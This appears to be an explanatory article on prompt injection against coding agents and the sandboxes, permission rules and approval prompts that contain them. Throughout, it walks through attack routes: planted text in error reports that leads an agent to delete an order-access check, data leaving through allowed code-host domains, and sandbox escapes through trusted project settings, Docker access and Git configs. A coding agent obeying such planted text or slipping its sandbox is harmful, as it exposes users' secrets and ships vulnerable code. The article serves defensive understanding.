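# Sandboxing, permissions and prompt injection in coding agents that work on repositories and production errors

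## What a coding agent does and how prompt injection reaches it

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code, running commands and calling outside services. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, review changes and maintain software, sometimes working alongside them and sometimes leaving them to run unattended on a server. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, including bug reports, proposed changes and error messages from a public website. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if its user or operator had written it. While a chatbot that follows such text gives a bad answer, a coding agent can run commands and change code, so it can expose a company's passwords or put a security hole in its product.

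These agents are already common in automated jobs. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 job definitions that mention Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that mention Google's Gemini CLI Action. Each of these packages starts an agent when something happens in a repository, the store of a project's files and their history. Some of the jobs may no longer run, so the counts are only a rough guide to use.

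### The loop around the model

A model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it, the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and enforces any rules that apply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's agent Codex. This harness puts standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one prompt. The model then either answers or calls a tool, for example to print a file. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a closing message.

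Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, so a file the agent opened in its first minute is still in the prompt an hour later, unless the harness has replaced a long conversation with a summary.

Tools can also come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to other services, such as an issue tracker or a database, and each connection can give the agent new text to read and new actions to take. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the harness's own command-line tool, so MCP tools have to supply their own safeguards.

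### One crash, one fix

Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes for some customers. A monitoring service records the crash and starts an agent. Sentry's *Autofix* guide describes a product that does roughly this job, so the product can serve as a representative example.

The error report reaches the model first. It contains an error message, a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the crash) and data about the event. Error messages often repeat what a visitor typed, even though the report looks like machine output. An outsider may not need to cause a crash either, because applications send errors to Sentry through an address, the DSN, that is often public. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* page says this is safe because the address lets people submit events but not read them. The page also says that anyone could send events with any content, but that such abuse is rare.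 That reasoning works for a dashboard that only people read, but when an agent reads the events, anyone who can submit one can put text in front of the model.

Autofix can start by itself when a problem has produced at least ten events, has occurred within the last 14 days and is rated fixable by a scoring model. These conditions filter out noise but don't check who sent the events. Once started, the agent can look up logs, performance traces and the code in every repository the company has linked.

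Most of that code comes from the company's own staff. Some comes from outside contributors whose work the company accepted long ago, and some from the authors of third-party packages. The repository may also hold instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads as guidance for the agent. Autofix automatically picks up rules files meant for Claude Code, Cursor and two other coding tools. An agent may read the project's issues as well. On GitHub an issue is a discussion thread about a bug or a request, and on a public project almost anyone with an account can open one. (Sentry uses the same word for a group of matching errors.)

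After the diagnosis, Autofix can write the fix itself or hand the work to an outside agent such as Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, which receives the diagnosis and the plan as its prompt. If text planted in the error report has distorted the diagnosis, the second agent receives the distorted version as its assigned task, and the attacker's influence may no longer be recognisable.

An agent with a command line will then usually run the project's tests. Their output goes into the prompt too, including whatever third-party packages print. The code that the tests run can also access anything the process can access, including files and stored credentials on that machine and perhaps the open internet.

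When a fix is ready, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the project, with a page for discussion. To do this, it needs a credential that can write to the repository, at least to a side branch. Anyone can read a pull request on a public project, so opening one also publishes its contents.

The pull request triggers the project's automatic checks on a continuous integration (CI) runner, a machine where the code host runs tests, reviews and other jobs whenever a repository changes. A job can use a workflow token, a temporary credential for reading or changing the repository. It may also have secrets, which are stored credentials such as a cloud account key. If a check fails, Autofix can read the failure and push another attempt, up to a limit.

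The agent also acts on review comments, but Sentry requires human reviewers on GitHub to have write access to the repository before the agent takes up their feedback. This requirement is a trust boundary: it separates content whose instructions an agent may follow from content it should treat only as data. Sentry describes no such check on the sender of an error event. It could hardly impose one on a public website, where the events come from ordinary visitors' browsers.

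### Where the agent runs

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the agent's loop and tools stay the same everywhere, but the code can execute in different places. Where it executes determines what an attacker can steal or break.

An agent running on a developer's machine can use that person's files, saved logins and connection to the company network unless something restricts it. In principle, the developer is usually there to refuse a strange request.

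When an agent runs on a CI runner, no person is present, and a stranger may be able to start the job. Someone who cannot write to a project can still fork it (copy the repository to their own account), change the copy and open a pull request from it. If the project has an agent review incoming pull requests, the model reads the outsider's text while its harness holds the project's workflow token. The project's settings determine what that token can do.

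The third place an agent can run is a machine in the vendor's cloud. Anthropic runs such sessions on its own infrastructure by default, or in an environment that the customer's organisation operates. This keeps the agent off the developer's laptop, but it still needs the code and a way to return its changes. Cloud agents can overlap with CI. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works in a short-lived environment on GitHub Actions, which also runs CI jobs. A project can set this agent to start whenever somebody opens an issue. GitHub acknowledges that an agent able to read code and push changes "entails certain risks".

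### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. Prompt injection arises from mixing trusted and untrusted text, and the victim is often the user.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile text into the application. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) gave an early account of it in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which studied GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model. They tested two goals: goal hijacking, which makes an application print the attacker's text, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its hidden instructions. In their tests, which are now dated, they used 35 sample application prompts, and 58.6% of hijacking attempts and 23.6% of leaking attempts succeeded against the strongest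 GPT-3 version they tried. Only 13.8% of hijacking attempts succeeded against the weakest version, perhaps because it was worse at following instructions of any kind.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never enters the conversation, but plants text where the model will later fetch it while handling an innocent user's request. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, where the planted text could sit in imported code. The paper compares processing retrieved outside text with running a program from an unknown author, and the comparison still holds up well.

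Coding agents mostly face indirect prompt injection. An injection is indirect because of who wrote the text, wherever it appears in the prompt. Some of the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues studied paste a pull request's description directly into the user's part of the prompt, but whoever wrote that description is still a stranger to the person who set up the agent.

That stranger is the usual attacker in this field. In the threat model of Isbarov and colleagues, the attacker can open a pull request from a fork or comment on an issue, but cannot push to the project's main branch, cannot read its secrets and has no administrator rights. In the crash example, the attacker can also send an error event. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) places this attacker at the lowest of three levels. The second level is attackers who publish MCP servers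 or add-ons, and the third is attackers who can tamper with network traffic. The lowest level deserves the most attention because the attacker needs only a free account, and sending an error event may not require even that.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell orders from data

Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never reads the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't be fixed this way. A model receives a single run of text and predicts the next token (a small piece of text), and nothing in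 that operation treats instructions differently from data.

Developers mark which parts of a model's input came from the operator, the user or a tool, and train the model to rank these sources. But the markers are only tokens, and nothing forces the model to follow them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly the markers affect the internal activity of four open models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took real messages from chatbot users and marked them as tool output. If the markers had determined the result, the classifier would have identified the messages as tool output. Instead, on average it gave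 "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" no more than 20%.

Attacks succeeded more often when the model mistook the command for user text. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, using the same command in different framings. The success rate was 2% when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so these figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

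Newer agents resist injection much better. In August 2026, Willison reported in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* on a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 indirect injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The models ran in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with automated checks, so the result reflects the models and the checks together. Willison welcomed the result but still doubted that any such mode could catch a malicious package whose installation looks like an ordinary step in running a project's tests.

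### The lethal trifecta, and a harm it misses

If a model obeys the wrong text, the harm depends on what the agent can do. In June 2025 Willison proposed a check called the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. An attacker can then plant text that directs the agent to collect the data and send it to them, which security researchers call exfiltration.

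The crash-fixing agent has the first two almost by definition, because it reads private code and production logs as well as error events from strangers. Whether it has an outward channel depends on the setup, but a public pull request or any web request is enough. Removing one of the three is not easy. *Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) considers a nearly identical job, in which a bug ticket starts a cloud agent that proposes a fix, and observes that production problems are hard to solve without production data and often hard to solve without searching the web.

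Cutting off the agent's own network access helps, but its pull request can get around this restriction. The agent's new code may run on a CI runner, which may have both secrets and an internet connection.

Prompt injection can do harm even when the agent has no access to private data. For example, an agent might work on an open-source shop, with no access to secrets and no network access beyond the repository. An attacker plants an error report that leads the model to attribute a crash to the check on who may view an order, and the agent's fix removes the check. The tests pass, a busy maintainer merges the change, and anyone can then view customers' orders, although no data leaked while the agent was working. Maloyan and Namiot list inserting vulnerable code as a separate goal from stealing data.

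In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the trifecta covers only exfiltration and endorsed a broader rule from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Whether the rule guards against the bad fix depends on whether the repository counts as a sensitive system. If it does, the agent has all three properties and a person must supervise it. If an open-source repository doesn't count, the agent has only two and may run unsupervised.

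A stricter principle, which David C credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this principle, the shop's agent would lose access to the private logs and the secrets once it had read an anonymous error report. On a public project it could still propose a fix, because any stranger with an account can do that, but the maintainer would have to review the fix as if a stranger had written it.

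## Sandboxes and virtual machines

A rule in the prompt cannot reliably limit an agent, because injected text may lead the model to ignore it. With isolation, the operating system or a hypervisor blocks an action regardless of what the model has read. Isolation does not stop an injection from succeeding, but it limits the resulting damage. On a developer's own machine, the usual form of isolation is an operating-system sandbox that comes with the agent.

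### One test command in a sandbox

Suppose the crash-fixing agent from the online shop runs on a developer's laptop. It has edited the checkout code, and the model produces a tool call containing the test command. The harness checks the call against its permission rules. If sandboxing is on, the harness also builds a policy that sets out which directories the command can write to, any it cannot read, and what network access it has.

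The operating system enforces this policy. On a Mac, the harness uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing system that comes with macOS. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands under a Seatbelt profile that matches the mode the user selected. On Linux, both Codex and Claude Code use bubblewrap, a small open-source program that starts a command with a restricted view of the machine, in which some directories are missing and others are read-only. The kernel, the core of the operating system, maintains this view, and a program has to go through it to open any file or network connection. Codex also applies seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which requests a program can make to the kernel.

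A test runner starts many other programs and loads third-party packages that neither the model nor the developer has read. Child processes inherit the sandbox's limits; OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. The sandbox therefore also covers attacks without prompt injection, such as hostile code in a package that runs during the tests.

If such a package tries to change the file that the developer's terminal loads whenever it opens, the kernel blocks the change because the file is outside the project. The package may then try to contact an unfamiliar server. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the server's name against an allowlist. If the name is missing, the developer sees a prompt, unless the company has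 locked the list and the request fails.

When the tests finish, the harness adds their output to the prompt. The sandbox doesn't filter that output, so an instruction planted in it still reaches the model.

Some legitimate commands can't work inside these limits. If the user agrees, Claude Code may retry such a command outside the sandbox, though an administrator can disable this option. A model that has read a planted instruction can also ask to run a command outside the sandbox, and the protection then depends on the user refusing.

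### Why file and network limits depend on each other

Anthropic introduced this sandbox in October 2025, and its *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without a network limit, an agent that can read the developer's SSH key (a credential for logging in to servers and code hosts) can send the key to an attacker. Without a file limit, the agent can escape the sandbox by altering a file that a program outside it relies on, and then use the network freely.

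By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only inside the working directory, but it can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories. Unless the user adds rules, private files elsewhere on the disk may be readable, and the proxy is the main safeguard against a command sending them off the machine.

The proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the server name the program supplies, without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach servers that are not on the allowlist. A company that needs a firmer guarantee can use its own proxy to decrypt and inspect all traffic.

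Codex has an optional proxy that also looks up the address behind each domain name and blocks names that lead to private addresses. Without this check, whoever owns an allowed name could point it at a machine inside the company's private network. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Codex turns network access off by default, but a user who turns it on without also turning on the proxy gives commands unrestricted outbound access.

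Stricter file rules are possible but somewhat less convenient. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes the configuration of a project whose agents handle unpublished reports of security flaws, any of which could contain planted text. The configuration blocks shell commands from reading the developer's home directory, except for the project folder, Git's settings, tool caches and a few other paths.

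Comments in the file explain the exceptions. GitHub's command-line tool, for instance, gets its login from the operating system's password store, which the sandbox blocks. The project therefore runs that tool outside the sandbox and relies on permission rules that require approval for writes and forbid commands that would print the login token. A link checker could not make secure connections through the sandbox's proxy on a recent version of macOS, so the project now checks only local links. The maintainers say only that the setup reduces the risk "to the project tree".

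### Containers and virtual machines

An operating-system sandbox shares most things with its host, including the kernel, the user account and every file that the policy doesn't hide, but it adds little delay and, on a Mac, needs no installation. A program inside the sandbox can escape through either a flaw in the kernel or a gap in the policy.

A container also shares the host's kernel, but it has its own set of files. The developer chooses which host folders to make available inside it, whereas a sandbox with broad read access exposes any folder the developer forgets to block. The entire agent can run in the container, including parts that a per-command sandbox doesn't cover. Code in the container can escape only through a kernel flaw or a careless configuration, such as one that gives it access to the service that controls the host's containers.

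The main drawback is that someone has to build an image containing the project's tools, keep it up to date and decide what to share with the container. Anything in the container is exposed to the code that runs there. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the credentials for Codex. It recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories, which rules out many of the cases where a developer would most want a container.

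Containers often block the kernel features that bubblewrap needs, which makes it harder to get both kinds of protection by running a sandbox inside a container. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for this situation, but Anthropic advises using it only where something else enforces isolation.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel. If hostile code takes over that kernel, it still has to get through the hypervisor or find something the user has shared with the host. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options it compares. A full virtual machine generally uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container, and the user needs a way to move code in and out. MicroVMs, stripped-down virtual machines, reduce the memory use and startup time. Docker offers a free product that runs agents in them.

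The security value of a separate kernel depends on how hard kernel flaws are to find. Finding them used to require scarce human expertise, but InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working exploits in expert-led tests. A December 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also supports strong isolation. Two models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, using routes that nobody had planted.

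For an agent that fixes crashes, the choice between a container and a virtual machine may matter less than what the agent can access from inside it. An agent in a virtual machine with a production password and an open internet connection can leak the password even if the hypervisor has no flaws.

### What the vendors turn on by default

OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen different defaults, both on the developer's machine and in the cloud.

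| Product | Isolation by default | Network access for commands by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | None; the user can turn on the sandbox | No sandbox limit; with the sandbox on, approved domains only |
| Codex on a developer's machine | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux | Off |
| Claude Code on the web | Virtual machine that Anthropic manages | Allowlist, through a proxy |
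| Codex cloud | Container that OpenAI manages | On during setup, then off |

Claude Code relies on permission rules and approval prompts until a user turns on the sandbox. Anthropic says that if the sandbox is turned on but cannot start, for example because a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A company can configure Claude Code to stop instead. The default is a poor choice for unattended work, because nobody may be there to see the warning.

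Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode. Commands can write to the current project and temporary directories, but the project's Git data and two folders of agent settings stay read-only. If the folder has no version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode, presumably because the user would have no easy way to undo Codex's edits. The agent's web search is separate from its commands' network access. By default, the search uses an index that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to text planted on live pages, but users should still treat the results as untrusted.

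Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, and Google's Gemini CLI also have local sandboxes. Researchers have found ways around both.

Users can turn these protections off. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, and Anthropic tells users to run it only in a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that covers the whole program. Codex has a full-access setting that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

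In the cloud, Codex splits a job into two phases. During setup, the environment can use the internet and any secrets the customer has configured, typically to install the packages the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline unless the customer has enabled internet access. This is a good default against data theft, because by the time the model reads a stranger's bug report, the configured secrets are gone and its commands have no connection. Working offline also means the agent can't test its fix against a live service or install a package that somebody forgot during setup.

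Claude Code on the web gives the agent more freedom by letting it control its whole virtual machine and reach the sites on a default allowlist while it works. A separate proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine. Anthropic leaves isolation and network control to customer organisations that host the sessions themselves.

Anthropic's separate kernel protects better against code that attacks the host machine, while Codex's offline phase protects better against an agent that sends data to the wrong place, which takes much less skill than attacking the host.

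### What Anthropic claimed for its sandbox

When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, it said that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Fewer prompts could well improve security, because people who see constant prompts may approve them without reading. But Anthropic didn't report how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether its staff paid more attention to the remaining prompts. It also didn't say how many people or commands the figure covers, and its engineers may work differently from other programmers.

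A large drop in prompts was likely, since the sandbox has a mode that runs commands without asking as long as they stay inside the boundary. A careless, very wide boundary would probably reduce prompts even further. The 84% drop is good evidence that most of the staff's work fitted inside the limits, which matters because developers tend to turn off a sandbox that keeps getting in their way.

According to documentation Anthropic published after that post, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, while built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host. This contradicts the post's claim that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" and unable to affect the user's overall security.

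The built-in file tools let the model read and edit files without using the command line, and the harness's permission rules limit what they can do. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at set points, such as after every edit. An MCP server for the shop's issue tracker might have its own login and internet connection, and its traffic would not pass through the sandbox's proxy. A hijacked agent could then post private data to the tracker even if every shell command stayed within the sandbox's limits.

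Anthropic now says that the per-command sandbox is not sufficient for fully unattended runs. One alternative is its sandbox runtime, a separate package that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the whole Claude Code process. The runtime, still in beta, covers file tools, hooks and MCP servers as well as commands. But Anthropic adds that any data the agent can read can leak if the isolation, whatever its form, permits outbound traffic, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage the code.

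The October claim was defensible for a single shell command under strict settings, but wrong for a whole session. Codex's sandbox covers more because it applies to built-in file operations as well as commands, but it doesn't cover MCP tools either.

### Files that other programs trust

Most published escapes from these sandboxes have not needed a kernel flaw. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the limits in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor. The researchers work at Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for this kind of problem, so it has an interest in showing that sandboxes fall short. But the vendors accepted the findings as valid, and most of the findings led to fixes.

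In most cases, the agent stayed within its rules. It wrote a file in the project folder, where it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file. A project folder holds settings that tell editors and other tools how to build, test and start the software. Those tools often act on these settings automatically, with all the developer's privileges. This was reasonable when one colleague wrote the settings and another reviewed them, but an agent can now write them mid-session after reading a stranger's text.

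Three of the flaws affected only Cursor and followed this pattern. Cohen and colleagues list all three as fixed, two of them in version 3.0.0. Another flaw affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Their agents could reach Docker, a background service that runs containers and has more access to the machine than the agents did. Through Docker, the agents could do things that the sandbox should have prevented. Pillar lists this flaw as fixed too. OpenAI also fixed a flaw in which Codex treated a command as safe based only on its name, and paid a bounty for the report.

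Both remaining findings were in Antigravity. In one, the sandbox allowed everything except a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete. The other again involved project settings. Google accepted both reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google did not patch them.

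Google had a point, because the attacker first has to get the developer to trust a poisoned repository or get the model to follow planted text. Recent models often resist such text, as the test of Claude Code's auto mode suggests. But a sandbox is supposed to work even when the model follows it. A vendor that discounts a sandbox flaw because the attacker must first fool the model is relying on the model to protect the sandbox.

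Vendors have responded partly by protecting particular files. Codex, for example, makes the Git folder read-only. Anthropic's runtime blocks changes to certain Git files, the project's MCP configuration and the files that a terminal loads at start-up. On a Mac, it checks each write as it happens. On Linux, it identifies the files to protect only once, at launch, so those in a repository that the agent downloads later lack this protection. Anthropic also warns that users may have left other settings files writable, and that an agent could use them to plant hooks or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox in the next session.

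These lists have the same weakness as Antigravity's list of known dangers, because someone has to think of every file that a tool might act on. Cohen and colleagues suggest running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. This would be more reliable but harder, since an editor's extensions often come from many authors. Moving the agent to a separate machine also works, as long as developers review its files before opening them on their own machine.

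### Code that runs before the sandbox starts

The next group of failures can happen without the model making a mistake. In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line agents (The Hacker News, *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents*, 2026). When one of these agents starts, its harness runs Git to check the state of the project. A repository's own Git settings can make Git run another program, and the affected harnesses let that program run outside the sandbox, with the user's privileges and without an approval prompt.

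Many coding agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before starting work in it. Heaton (2026) reports in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* that hostile code in a repository could run before the user accepted that prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent. In Qwen Code, it could run before the user logged in.

OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.131.0, and Cursor's command-line agent and the open-source agent goose also received fixes. Anthropic fixed one of two flaws in Claude Code in version 2.1.196. When Manifold tested again on 1 September, the other Claude Code flaw was still open, as were those in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. Heaton found no report that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack.

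The attack works only if the repository arrives as a set of files, for instance in a zip archive or a shared folder. An ordinary clone, a copy that Git downloads from a code host, gets fresh settings instead of the hostile ones. A crash-fixing agent that clones the company's own code onto a cloud machine therefore isn't exposed to this attack, but a developer who opens a sample project attached to a support ticket could be, since asking an agent what the project does is a natural first step.

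Such problems can also return after a fix. Heaton notes that Anthropic changed Claude Code's start-up order in November 2025 to avoid running Git before the trust prompt, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a later version.

Cloning isn't always a safeguard, either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* covers an earlier Manifold finding, published in August 2026, that a cloned repository could run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before the trust prompt. The commands ran outside the sandbox even when the user had turned it on. Cursor shipped a fix for the early execution within three days of the report. It then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, so users would have had little reason to update quickly.

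Even when a trust prompt appears on time, it may not make clear what the user is agreeing to. Datadog Security Labs showed that once a developer trusts a repository, code from it can run in Codex or Claude Code before the developer types a first request. Codex already required a separate review of hooks, but the researchers got around it through the project's MCP configuration, which could start any program the attacker chose. Many developers probably think they are only letting the agent read and edit the project, when they are also letting the project run programs on their computer.

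A per-command sandbox can't contain programs that the harness starts itself. A container or virtual machine around the whole agent would confine those programs to what is inside it, as long as the developer opens the repository only there.

### Allowed destinations that carry data out

A network allowlist limits which servers an agent may contact, but it usually doesn't restrict which accounts on those servers can receive data. The code host is the hardest case because an agent that fixes bugs generally needs to reach GitHub, where an attacker can open a free account. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a path for exfiltration. Data can also leave through comments and pull requests, which the proxy allows because the domain is approved.

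Removing the code host from the list isn't practical if the agent has to return its work. Claude Code on the web uses a narrower check for Git traffic. Its Git proxy holds the user's credential, examines each operation and can reject a push to any branch other than the one configured for the session. Anthropic says the proxy also validates the destination repository. This stops an agent from pushing the shop's private code through Git to a stranger's repository on the same approved host. The proxy doesn't check whether code pushed to the correct branch contains something private, so a secret copied into a source file could still go out with the fix.

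## Permission rules and approval prompts

The harness uses permission rules to decide whether to run an action, whereas a sandbox limits a program that is already running. An action is a single tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Text in a prompt or an instruction file can change what the model attempts, but not what the harness permits.

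### How the harness decides

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule refuses an action, an ask rule brings up an approval prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. The harness checks them in that order and acts on the first match, however narrow or broad the rule is. If a company denies every command for its cloud provider, a developer can't use an allow rule to exempt the one command that lists files. That can be annoying, but it also keeps a careless allow rule from weakening a deny rule.

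Hooks run before the rules and can also refuse an action. According to Anthropic, the deny and ask rules still apply even if a hook approves the action.

If no rule matches, the session's permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads project files and runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, but it asks a person before most other actions.

Codex, by contrast, normally runs commands inside the sandbox without a prompt and requests approval only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use at OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval.

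### Three actions under two configurations

Suppose the online shop's crash-fixing agent runs in Claude Code on a developer's laptop, in Manual mode and with the sandbox off. In the strict configuration, the developer has added a deny rule for the file that holds the shop's passwords and an ask rule for package installs. In the permissive configuration, a single allow rule covers every package manager command, including those that start the tests.

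The agent first reads the checkout code, which both configurations allow without a prompt because reading a file changes nothing on the machine. If the agent tries to open the password file, the strict configuration's deny rule blocks it. The rule covers the built-in file tools and the common file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself.

The agent then tries to run the tests. Under the permissive configuration, they run at once. Under the strict one, the developer sees the command, a short description of it and a choice of answers. One answer approves only this run. Another also saves a rule that allows commands beginning the same way in every later session in the repository. Each saved rule can therefore make the strict configuration more permissive. Once approved, the tests can also read the password file that the agent couldn't open.

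Finally, the agent tries to install a package that its fix needs. The ask rule triggers a prompt, even if the developer has since saved an allow rule for the same command. In the permissive configuration, the installation starts without anyone reviewing it.

### What the text of a command leaves out

A rule for shell commands compares the command's text with a pattern. An install command may name just one package, but the package manager also downloads its dependencies. Depending on the package manager and its settings, it may then run scripts included in these packages, and those scripts can start other programs. None of this appears in the command. The same command can also later become harmful if somebody takes over a package author's account and publishes a malicious version.

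Claude Code examines commands fairly closely. For example, it splits a chain of commands into its parts and requires permission for each. But there is often more than one way to start a program, and Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for a command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

A sandbox's limits apply to every program the installation starts, so nobody has to predict which ones it will start. But a sandbox can't check whether the installation makes sense for the task, and permission rules also cover the MCP tools that Claude Code's sandbox leaves out. The two can work together, since a specific ask rule, such as the one for package installs, still triggers a prompt even when the sandbox lets Claude Code run shell commands without asking.

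Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how much a judgement based on text can miss. In one of their examples, the same build command deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another, because each project's build file defines what the command does. They built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. With the six existing systems they tested, 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, depending on the system.

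Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a container without network access and gives a model a report of what changed. If the model flags the changes, Caper undoes them. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. The approach is promising for package installs, but the container would need access to a package registry, and a trial run can't reveal harm that takes effect only after the shop's website is live.

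### Approval fatigue

People who answer the same question many times a day tend to stop reading it, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. These figures are weaker evidence of approval fatigue than they seem, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

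A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it was about to replace these prompts with its own product. Still, the commands were meant to be easy to spot, and a real attacker would try to make the request look routine.

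Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" option just to get rid of them.

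Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if the prompt contains the relevant information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything. In 31, the user approved a command whose effect the prompt didn't explain, such as running a setup script that looked routine but contained other code.

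### Modes that ask less often

Claude Code's other modes change what happens when no rule allows or denies an action. One mode accepts file edits in the project without asking but still asks about most commands. Plan mode lets the agent investigate and propose changes, and normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The dontAsk mode refuses any action that would otherwise trigger a prompt. It suits a CI runner, where nobody is present to answer, but somebody has to list the permitted commands in advance.

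The bypass mode skips nearly all prompts, though deny rules still apply. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode. Many other users had given the agent nearly as much freedom by writing an allow rule for a general-purpose language such as Python, which lets the agent run any program it can write. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI.

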